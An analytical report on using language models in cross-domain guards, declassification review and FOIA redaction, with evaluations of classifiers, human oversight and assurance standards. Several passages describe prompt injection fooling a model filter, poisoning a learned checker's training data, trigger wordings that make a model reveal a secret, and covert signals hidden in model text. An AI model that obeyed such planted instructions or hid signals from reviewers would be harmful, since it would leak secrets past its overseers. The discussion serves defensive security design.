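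Labels can also lose their meaning as they move between networks. Lagonsin (2026), in *Janusnet launches Accord for defence metadata security*, describes a commercial product that validates labels and translates them between the systems of different organisations and countries. This should prevent some mistakes, but if the original label is wrong, an accurate translation of it will be wrong too.

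A second check can compare the label with the text. Forbidden-word lists do this crudely, and machine learning can improve on them by using labelled examples to find which words tend to appear with classified content. For the firm, such a checker might learn that "coast" matters when it appears near "chilled", even if neither word is on a list.

However, a naive learned checker is open to manipulation. An attacker who can send it many drafts can find a wording that passes, and one who can mislabel its training documents can train it to ignore a topic. One proposed defence is to record what information enters a controlled working environment. The record gives a partial indication of what an outgoing document could have drawn on, so the checker doesn't have to judge the document against everything the organisation knows.

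*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, MIT Lincoln Laboratory technical report, September 2025) tested whether models could recover the original classification of declassified American documents. The text came from imperfect scans, and some documents still contained their old markings, which a model could copy without judging the content. The best model, DeBERTa, a language model often used to sort text into categories, correctly identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents, which were a small minority of the collection.

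A model with that recall would label nearly three in ten Top Secret documents too low. Some might be labeled Secret, which would keep them off an unclassified network but not a Secret one. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain. A newer model would probably score higher, but if officials often overclassify, a perfect score would mean the model had learned to overclassify too. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving future models the official classification guides.

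The same recall is more useful in a second check. Suppose the firm sends out 10,000 documents a year marked Low, and ten of them should have been marked High. The guard's label check would pass all ten. A learned checker with 70% recall would stop about seven. If it also stopped 2% of the harmless documents, staff would have to read about 200 harmless documents to find those seven. That amount of reading is reasonable for a government, though perhaps not for a firm whose secrets are worth less.

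### Proposals and official rules for AI

Some vendors want guards to carry data to AI systems. In Nextgov's *Bridging the gap*, two engineers from Everfox, which makes guards, describe an analyst who wants to use a powerful AI tool on a classified network to study social media posts and commercial imagery. A guard transfers this public material up to the classified network, where the engineers expect the tool to cut the analyst's work from hours to minutes. The guard mainly keeps out malicious files. The tool's findings would still have to pass through a trusted downgrader before moving to a less classified network.

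Official rules specify who may approve a release in more detail than which technology may help. Under the Australian rules of June 2026, a "trustworthy source" must review, authorise and sign anything exported from a Secret or Top Secret system. That source may be a person or a service, as long as the organisation's chief information security officer has verified and authorised it. The wording doesn't reserve the role for people, but it doesn't mention language models either, and reading it as approval of them would go too far. In New Zealand's manual, trusted sources are designated personnel.

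The detailed American requirements are on restricted government websites, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, so outsiders can't check how the agency would treat a model used as a filter. According to Adam, any change to a guard has to go through a laboratory assessment, and a completely new guard takes at least two to five years to build. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an agency would have to freeze one version and might find it outdated by the time the tests were over.

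### Three places for a model

The easiest place to put a language model is in front of the guard, as a writer on the High network. The guard treats its output like other writers' output. If the model only fills in the firm's form, the schema limits the damage from any mistake or manipulation. If it writes free text, a person must read every notice and could easily miss a leak hidden in the word order. A model can also produce drafts far faster than people can read them, so human review would become less reliable as the firm came to depend on it more.

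A model could instead be one of the filters inside the guard, able to block a file but not change it. In a linear pipeline, a file has to pass every filter, so adding this one can't release anything that the others would have stopped. The model might notice that "chilled" and "coast" together point to Harwick, if the firm gave it the list of sites. If a prompt injection made it approve a bad file, the firm would be no worse off than before it added the model. This is probably the best use of a model in a guard, as long as nobody removes the human reviewer because the model seems to be doing her job. If a model rewrites files, its output needs to go through all the other filters.

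The third possibility is to replace the reviewer, or the whole guard, with the model. Replacing the whole guard makes little sense, since a model can't physically enforce one-way flow as a diode does, and ordinary code checks schemas and signatures more reliably. Replacing the reviewer is more appealing because human review is slow and expensive, but the model's judgment would then be the only check on the meaning of free text, and engineers can't examine a large model the way they can examine a short filter.

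Two models from different developers would meet the American definition of independence as written, because their code would differ. But they would probably have been trained on much of the same text, so they could miss the same clue about Harwick, just as the models that Palacios and colleagues tested sometimes missed the same identifiers.

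## Models that propose redactions for human approval

Governments have mostly kept human reviewers and given them a model's proposals. The model marks passages to remove, or sorts whole documents into release and withhold, and an official decides. How much control the official really has varies by agency.

### The State Department's cables

The US State Department has published the fullest results. It reviews diplomatic cables, the reports that embassies send home, before they lose their classification at 25 years. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the reviewing division, described the project in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). His staff reviewed just over 100,000 cables a year and expected to have more than 650,000 a year to review by 2030.

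The department uses a classifier, which sorts text but doesn't write any, trained on reviewers' decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classifier gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. Cables that score below 0.10 are released, those above 0.90 are withheld, and people decide the rest. Cables rarely need redaction, so the decision usually covers the whole document.

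In a test on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96% of the time, according to Government Executive (2023). Charlston reports that the model was right on 99.29% of the cables it marked for release and 81.43% of those it marked for withholding.

The department then used the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. Reviewers checked some of its decisions, and the data scientists retrained it and ran it again.

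| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose to release | 60% | 91% |
| Model chose to withhold | 1% | 1% |
| Model unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

Reviewers read every cable that the model marked for withholding or as uncertain, but only a random sample of those it marked for release. The department accepted the model's decision on 80% of the year's cables without anyone reading them.

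The department declassified 98% of the cables, so a program that released everything would have come close to the 99.5%. In the second sample, reviewers would have withheld about ten of the cables that the model chose to release. At that rate, the 97,000 or so cables that nobody read include nearly 500 that a reviewer would have withheld, though the sample is so small that the true number could be half or almost double that. Reviewers withheld about 2,400, so the process probably caught around five in six of the sensitive cables.

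The 58.1% agreement has a different explanation. Stehle and colleagues found that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and the department corrected them. Low agreement can therefore result from the reviewers' errors rather than the model's.

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number people had to read by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Charlston writes that human experts exercise "final judgment", but for four in five cables they judged the thresholds and the sample rather than the cable itself.

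### One model or many

A public meeting that month featured State and Defense Department projects, according to *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) by the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on declassification. At the meeting, ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory working for the Defense Department, argued against relying entirely on a "black box" such as a large language model. Its engineers proposed a separate small model for each exemption in an agency's declassification guide. One might look for the names of countries near certain keywords, and another for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm.

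Under this design, software first checks a document for old markings and for information that belongs to other agencies. It then uses word lists to apply the simplest exemptions automatically. Other exemptions always go to a human reviewer, and the software collects context for her, such as every passage that mentions both "1974" and "Saigon". She can point at a highlighted phrase to see which rule caused the highlight. ARLIS also suggested combining this software with the State Department's classifier, so that when the classifier's result is uncertain, the reviewer at least learns which exemption might apply.

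A reviewer can check such a highlight quickly, and engineers can repair one rule without affecting the others. But the design finds only what someone has written a rule for. ARLIS allowed for the use of language models where they suit the task, and their best use is probably to look for clues that no rule covers.

In November 2026 the Defense Department was introducing a system to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Managing that material doesn't require a model to propose what to release, so the system isn't yet evidence about using models to propose redactions for human approval.

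### Public records requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies must often redact a record passage by passage. They received 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, the most ever and up by a million from a decade earlier, according to Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is acquiring a Google tool to suggest redactions. Yildirim (2026) reports the plan in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, and adds that employees will still review the suggestions. The Interior Department uses Microsoft tools to find possible lawyer-client exchanges, and the Justice Department uses a Veritone product to redact video.

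24matins' *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026) reports that Homeland Security planned to use automated help on more than 10% of its requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000 documents, by the end of September. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* says the department receives more than a million requests a year, so the figure probably counts requests rather than documents.

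For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) sent information requests to 44 public bodies. Only one was actively using AI to redact. Half said they held no formal redaction policy, so their reviewers would have nothing to check a model's proposals against.

### The health department's 13,089 pages

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing a system that finds records, removes duplicates and proposes redactions with a reason for each. Robles (2026) reported on the pilot on 30 November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, in one job the system processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. The pages that people checked had no unredacted names, personal addresses or identifying numbers.

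HHS does not say how many pages people checked or how they chose them, so the result means very little. The department also reports an error rate below 5% without defining an error. It states that analysts review and approve every suggestion, but analysts who reviewed all 148,813 redactions would have seen almost every page, and the phrase "in the pages manually reviewed" suggests that they did not.

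The missing number matters because of a simple rule about samples. Suppose a fraction p of the pages contain a missed identifier. If people check n pages chosen independently at random, the chance that they find no miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if they find nothing, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

| Pages checked, no misses found | Highest plausible share of faulty pages | Faulty pages in the whole job |
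|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 393 |
| 300 | 1% | 131 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 39 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

The rule assumes that the checkers drew pages from the whole job. If they read 300 pages of one long report, they learned only about that report. The rule also assumes that they notice every missed redaction. In the hospital tests by Neamatullah and colleagues, one person working alone found about 81% of identifiers. If the checkers catch misses at that rate, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

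Even excellent software would miss many items in a job this size. If all 148,813 redactions were correct and the system's recall was 99.9%, it missed about 149 items. If those were home addresses in a public release, each one could lead to harm. Checking a sample can show that misses are rare, but if an agency can't tolerate even one, somebody has to read every page.

### Missing secrets and hiding too much

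Critics expect models both to miss secrets and to hide more than the law allows, and Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, found one model doing both. They tested Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computer, so unreviewed documents never have to leave the building. The model had to find sentences that fall under the deliberative process privilege, an exemption for opinions and advice that officials give before a decision. The privilege covers a suggestion to expand a public programme, for example, but not an estimate of how many prisoners receive benefits improperly.

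The test used 4,502 sentences from the papers of two Clinton White House officials. Experts had marked 1,291 of these sentences as deliberative. The best method told the model to reason in steps and showed it five examples like those it had previously got wrong. With this method, the model had a recall of 80% and a precision of 54%. It missed about 258 deliberative sentences and wrongly marked about 870 others, more than a quarter of the sentences the agency should have released under this test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well when asked a single plain question.

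Recall fell from 80% to 46% when further copies of the small model checked the first one's answers, because the checkers rejected too many correct proposals. Larger current models would probably do better than either model tested, but the experts had labelled each sentence without its context, and Larooij and Graus acknowledge that the law can be read in different ways.

Larooij and Graus prefer high recall because they argue that a missed secret does more harm than a needless redaction. That is sensible for an informant's name but harder to justify for officials' opinions in old policy debates, since the law exists to prevent needless secrecy about them.

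Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in FedScoop, argues that agencies already redact too much and that a model trained on their past responses will do the same. The State Department's model did copy its reviewers' decisions, but it proposed withholding only 1% of cables, so the risk of over-redaction depends on the decisions a model is trained to copy. A language model that works from the text of the law may reproduce less of an agency's past over-redaction, though agency guidance in its instructions could reintroduce it.

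Given officials' incentives, over-redaction will probably be more common than missed redactions, though missed redactions will probably do more damage. The State Department guards against needless secrecy by having people read every cable that the model recommends withholding. HHS does not separately report how many of its 148,813 redactions were unnecessary.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

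Good suggestions help people review documents. In *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers*, participants looked for sensitive information in government documents with no predictions, moderately accurate predictions or perfect predictions. Larooij and Graus cite related work in which predictions substantially improved both accuracy and speed. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, however, annotators worked faster but not much better when software had already marked identifiers in pathology reports. The paper warns that a poor tool could lower the quality of their work.

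Human approval matters most when the model's suggestion is wrong. In one experiment, people trained to classify government documents were more accurate when a model gave them a correct suggestion. Wrong suggestions led them to make more mistakes on short documents, but not on full-length ones. This effect was strongest when the model explained its suggestion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, so an agency should make rejecting a proposed redaction as quick as accepting it. Participants who thought well of AI also corrected fewer wrong labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did.

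These experiments show that people sometimes approve a model's mistakes. They don't measure how often officials do so after months of approving proposals that are nearly always right. Agencies could measure this themselves, but none of those described here has published a figure.

### Making approval a real decision

Reviewing the HHS job at one minute a page would take 218 hours, or 27 eight-hour days. An agency may decide that this is too slow and check a sample instead, but then it shouldn't claim that people approved every redaction. Software can record how long each page stays on the screen. An average of three seconds would show that reviewers didn't read every page, although a longer average wouldn't prove that they did.

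The reviewer also has to check what the model left unredacted. If she checks only the redactions in the firm's memo, she could correctly approve every one and still let "chilled" and "coast" through. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of omission, and cites research in which people relied less on a machine when they had to decide before seeing its advice. Having reviewers decide first on every page would bring back most of the work the model was meant to avoid, but they could mark a random sample of clean pages themselves and compare their marks with the model's.

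Supervisors can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in the model's proposed redactions. They might uncover some names that the model had found and cover some harmless sentences, then have software reverse these changes before release. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted names, she is finding about 80%. If she also finds 40 names that the model itself missed, it probably missed about 50 in total, so about ten are still exposed. The true number is probably higher, because the names a model misses tend to be unusual ones that people may miss as well.

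Finally, a named person has to be accountable for the release and have the power to refuse it. That will be difficult in offices that are losing staff. More than 600 government information specialists have left since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from Homeland Security, according to FedScoop. Homeland Security has nevertheless classed its planned redaction tool as not "high-impact", which exempts it from stricter risk controls. Marshall thinks the government should presume that AI used for FOIA work is high-impact, and notes that the Justice Department has still not issued the guidance on AI that an advisory subcommittee requested in 2024.

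When nobody reads the individual document, as with most of the State Department's cables, the official who set the thresholds and accepted the sample should be responsible. If one of those cables turns out to identify a living source, that official should have to explain why they considered a check of 2,037 cables enough.

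## What assurance a model would need as a trusted downgrader

An official who accepts a check of 2,037 cables instead of reading all of them is judging how much evidence is enough. Evaluators of secure computer systems have had written criteria for this since 1983, when the US government drew up the Orange Book. The criteria separate what a component does from its assurance, the evidence that it does what security depends on. Williams explains that this mainly means technical assurance, which makes it less likely that someone will subvert a security mechanism, whereas "social assurance" only makes people more confident in the mechanism. A model with millions of satisfied users may have plenty of social assurance but very little technical assurance.

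### What evaluators have demanded

The Orange Book, reprinted in FAS's *The Rainbow Books*, sorts systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. At B3, the second-highest class, the trusted computing base must check every access, resist tampering and be "small enough to be subjected to analysis and tests". Developers must leave out of it any code that isn't needed for security. Testers who thoroughly understand the system then study its design, source code and compiled code. The system fails if they find any flaw in the design, or more than a few correctable flaws in the code.

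A1 requires more formal evidence. The developer must write a mathematical specification of the system's behavior and show, partly by formal methods, that it is consistent with a model of the security policy. Someone then matches the specification to the source code, by hand if necessary, so even A1 does not require a proof about the code itself. The developer must also control every change to the hardware, software and documents, and protect the master copy.

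The international scheme that followed, Common Criteria (2022), has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. EAL4 is the highest that a developer can probably afford for an existing product. EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy, a simple layered design and a complete mapping from the design to the implementation. Evaluators also look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit. At EAL7, the developer must formally describe the product's interfaces and high-level design and, as Common Criteria (2012) specifies, prove that the two correspond. Evaluators repeat all the developer's tests instead of a sample. The proof covers only the design, so assurance about the code still comes from the mapping and tests.

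Few products reach that level. The standard describes EAL7 as practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), security chips and Java Card platforms, which run small programs on smart cards, account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years. Even their developers had trouble with the 2022 edition's rule that the formal model must cover every security function. European certifiers now accept a model of selected parts, such as a chip's memory management, and ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) sets out this concession for the European Union's scheme. The final draft of the next edition, from ISO/IEC (2025), keeps both levels.

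TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified the Fort Fox, a one-way data diode, at EAL7 with two additions. The Everfox Data Guard reached EAL4 with additions, according to Corsec's *Everfox Data Guard Now Common Criteria Evaluated*. Developers choose which level to apply for, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it fits the pattern that only very simple components reach the top level.

### The same demands on a language model

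Assurance first requires a precise specification. Lee (1999), in *Essays about Computer Security*, wrote that the policy a system is to enforce "must be static and must be precisely known". The specification for the firm's form fits on one line, because the disruption field holds either "yes" or "no". A rule for free text, such as "nothing that rules out a site", depends on what the readers know, so what it forbids changes when a contractor learns who runs the loading bay at Harwick. The firm would also need a specification of the model itself, but there is no complete description of what a large model will write about every possible memo other than the model.

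The design is no easier to evaluate. Under the Common Criteria, a developer must describe each module's purpose in enough detail that no design decisions remain, and an evaluator should readily see how the code achieves that purpose. Nobody assigned a purpose to any particular weight in a model (weights are the numbers that training adjusts). Although an evaluator can read every weight, nobody can identify the ones that keep "Harwick" out of a summary.

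Interpretability research tries to recover such explanations after training. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that are associated with particular concepts, and tools such as Sightline and GIF estimate which parts of the input influenced an output. These findings can help an evaluator choose tests or locate a fault, but they can't replace a design. The evaluator needs to know that nothing else in the model affects the release, and a partial explanation doesn't show that.

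Engineers would need two proofs to show that a model's code matches its specification. They could in principle prove that the software running the model does the arithmetic its design prescribes. They would then have to prove that this arithmetic, with the model's weights, obeys the release rule. A model that has read the memo almost certainly breaks an exact rule such as delimited release. It could satisfy a looser rule such as "don't give the site away", but nobody has a formal version of that rule to prove it against.

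Researchers have so far avoided this problem by proving narrower claims. Garby and colleagues, for example, proved facts about the program around the model. Researchers have also proved facts about small neural networks, such as that a slight change to an image can't change its label. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, developers will be able to verify more of the surrounding code, but they will still need an exact statement of what free text may reveal.

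Changes to a model are also hard to control. A1 requires tools that compare each new version with the last, to confirm that only the intended changes were made. For ordinary code, the comparison produces a list of altered lines that a person can read, but retraining a model can alter almost every weight, and a list of altered weights doesn't show which behaviour changed. A Defense Department manual quoted in the Orange Book also required new approval for software changes that affect security and for any change in declassification procedures. That rule would seem to require the firm to get approval for each new version of the model, and probably for each new prompt. If the firm rents the model over the internet, it may not find out when the supplier changes the model.

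### Covert channels in bits per second

A covert channel is a path that a program can use to pass information against the security policy, for example by varying how long it takes to respond. The Orange Book requires developers to search for such channels and work out the maximum rate of each. It classes rates above 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time, as high, and says that a system with such a channel probably should not be called secure. It treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also says that, wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

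The firm's notices would easily pass, even though a single notice could reveal the whole secret. A ten-word notice can carry about 100 bits, so one notice a quarter averages one bit every 22 hours, nearly 8,000 times slower than the rate at which recording should start.

In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) objected to judging covert channels by their speed. If the secret is the answer to one yes-or-no question, a channel that leaks a millionth of a bit per second reveals it in almost 12 days. In another of their examples, a channel sends one bit about every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. An attacker who asks the same question repeatedly can be 99% sure of the answer in around five hours. They complained that developers treated security policy "as an ideal to approach, not as a requirement to meet".

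When a downgrader can only choose from a short list of outputs, each release can carry only a limited number of bits, so the firm should count the bits in each release and keep a total. Free text has no comparable limit, and a model's wording could carry hidden signals that a reviewer would not notice.

### Randomness is the smaller problem

Evaluators need repeatable tests, and engineers know how to provide them for language models. This addresses the common objection that a model can't be a trusted component because it gives different answers to the same question.

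*The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates two causes of variation in a model's output, one in the sampling and one in the serving system. It notes that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, deals only with the sampling. Always choosing the most likely token also removes the randomness in sampling, but the output can still vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The software that runs a model processes many people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of its additions. The same prompt can therefore produce different text on a busy server than on a quiet one.

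*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests in the lab's test produced 80 different answers without random sampling. After the lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the first version of this fix. It also describes a method that mainly slows requests that need repeatable answers, which would suit a firm that makes few releases.

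Products that advertise repeatable output don't always deliver it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs for running models. With one small Google model, every configuration they tried gave some mismatches in every kind of test. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also have a computer-checked proof that, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always give the same output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software can still give different text on different types of processor.

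Repeatability also has a security benefit. If High and Low users share a server whose output isn't repeatable, the text a Low user receives can depend on how busy the High users are, which creates a small covert channel.

But Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong output. If a repeatable model names Harwick in its summary of a memo, it will do so every time it summarizes that memo. A program that chooses at random between two approved sentences isn't repeatable, but an evaluator could check it in an afternoon. Engineers can turn off a model's randomness, but no setting will give it a specification or a design that someone can inspect.

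### How far testing can go

The firm could try to make up for this by running many tests. Under the sampling rule used for the health department's pages, it would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial failed, it would need about 4.7 million in all.

Someone also has to decide whether each output leaks. At one minute each, three million outputs would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. Another model could check them faster, but it would pass any leak it failed to recognise. The trials must be independent and use memos like the firm's real ones, so 100 rewordings of one memo don't count as 100 trials. Each new version of the model needs its own full set of trials.

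All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a particular sequence of five words in an email makes the model reveal the site. If testers write random five-word strings from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each string has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of matching that sequence. Three million tests would have about three chances in a billion of finding it. The attacker can study how the model responds and refine his attempts, and he has to succeed only once. Passing every known attack is also weak evidence, as Shim and colleagues found when they devised new attacks.

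Testing is much more informative when testers understand how the component works. Even for the Orange Book's C classes, testers had to take the developer's course on the system's internals before testing it. They then had to devise at least five attacks of their own, which would be far too few for a language model. If a line of code accepts only "yes" and "no", a tester can try both words and one other, and see from the code why every other word will fail too. With a language model, the result for one memo is weak evidence about the next, because a small change in wording may change the output.

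### Safety cases and official guidance

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It can combine proofs, measurements and human judgment, so it suits a system that contains a language model better than the older criteria do.

The safety case for the firm's yes-or-no notice would be short. A named official has approved both sentences, and verified code sends one of them on a fixed date and discards anything else the model writes. The notice therefore reveals at most one bit, which the firm has decided contractors may have. If the model writes and releases the notice itself, the safety case has to include the claim that the model will not reveal the site in any other words, and the only evidence for that claim is a set of tests. Writing the safety case makes this gap in the evidence easy to see but doesn't provide the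 missing evidence.

Official guidance is more useful for containing models than for certifying them. In its advice on prompt injection, the National Cyber Security Centre argues against making a model the last check on a release, and the Australian rules on exports don't explain what evidence would be required for a language model. No EAL7 component deals specifically with training data or learned weights. An evaluator could extend the existing headings to cover them, but would have to devise the tests.

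### Four roles for a model

The evidence a model needs depends on what happens to its output.

| Role | What a mistake can do | What the firm must verify | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes redactions or a draft to a person | Mislead the reviewer | That nothing leaves without her approval | What the model misses and how much of that she catches |
| Chooses from an approved menu | Send the wrong entry | The code that accepts only listed entries and limits how often the model chooses | How often the choice is right |
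| Writes under a mathematical bound | Leak up to the bound, or write something false | The proof, and the code that enforces it | Usefulness, and whether attacks reveal a fault in the code |
| Writes freely and releases the text | Reveal anything it has read | Its behaviour on every input | Leaks under every attack the testers can devise |

In the first three roles, the model stays outside the trusted computing base, in line with the Orange Book's rule about leaving out code that security doesn't need. The code that checks a menu choice does one small job, so it could plausibly reach the assurance levels that diodes and smart-card chips have reached. An evaluator wouldn't have to examine the model, though the firm would still want to know how often it chooses "no disruption" when deliveries will be late.

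The model has the first role only if the reviewer makes the decision. When the State Department accepted most of its classifier's choices without anyone reading the cables, the classifier was in effect choosing from a menu of "release" and "withhold". That menu restricts the classifier to two outputs but doesn't limit what information gets out, because "release" sends out a whole cable. A menu is safe only if every option on it would be acceptable to send to the readers.

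For the third role, making tests repeatable can weaken the mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy depends on random choices that the reader can't predict. If the firm records the seed to repeat a run, it must label the seed High, because a reader with the seed could work out what the randomness was meant to hide.

The fourth role puts the whole model inside the trusted computing base, where it fails nearly every demand.

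### People hold the fourth role already

The officials who write tearlines work without a formal specification or a proof of correctness, and no evaluator can inspect their reasoning. Their results are far from perfect, as the hospital tests showed.

A model is also easier to examine than a person. The firm can test it overnight on 10,000 invented memos, some of them hostile, and repeat the test a year later on an exact copy. The model has no debts that a foreign agent could exploit. If it leaked less than the officials it replaced and released more, refusing to use it because it lacks a proof would reduce both secrecy and openness. A1 is therefore the wrong standard for any component that has to understand sentences. But comparing average error rates is not enough, because people and models fail in different ways.

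Unlike tests of a model, vetting covers years of a person's conduct, and governments have long experience of how people with such records behave. Clearances do fail, as Edward Snowden's did. But a cleared reviewer who found an instruction in a file to release that file would probably report it, while a model might obey. The firm's tests also apply only to the model tested, which its developer may replace within months.

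Another is individual accountability, which the Orange Book requires whenever someone invokes the security policy. A reviewer who exposes a source can lose her job or go to prison, so she has a reason to be careful. The firm can hold an official responsible for the model's releases. He would then be careful about approving the model but would have little influence over any single notice.

A faster system can release more mistakes before anyone notices. The health department's system worked about 27 times as fast as a person reading a page a minute. If both misunderstood the same line of the guide, the system would make about 27 times as many mistakes in a day. The firm could use ordinary code to limit the number of releases per day, but that would give up much of the benefit of using a model.

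The most serious difference is that every office using the same model shares its errors. A wording that fools one office's human reviewer may fail at the next office, but if 20 offices use the same model, it will probably work at all of them. Software that makes the model's output repeatable will also make the attack repeatable. Human reviewers can make the same mistake together, as the State Department's did when they misread their guidance. One repair to a shared model helps every office, but an attacker may have used the flaw everywhere before anyone finds it.

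A fair comparison would give officials and the model the same documents, including some that an attacker had tampered with. Independent attackers would then try to recover the secrets from both sets of releases. The firm should compare the worst leaks as well as the average, and repeat the test for each new version of the model. A good result would justify letting the model release material whose exposure the firm could tolerate, but not giving it the name of a living source, because the test could easily have missed the one wording that reveals the name.
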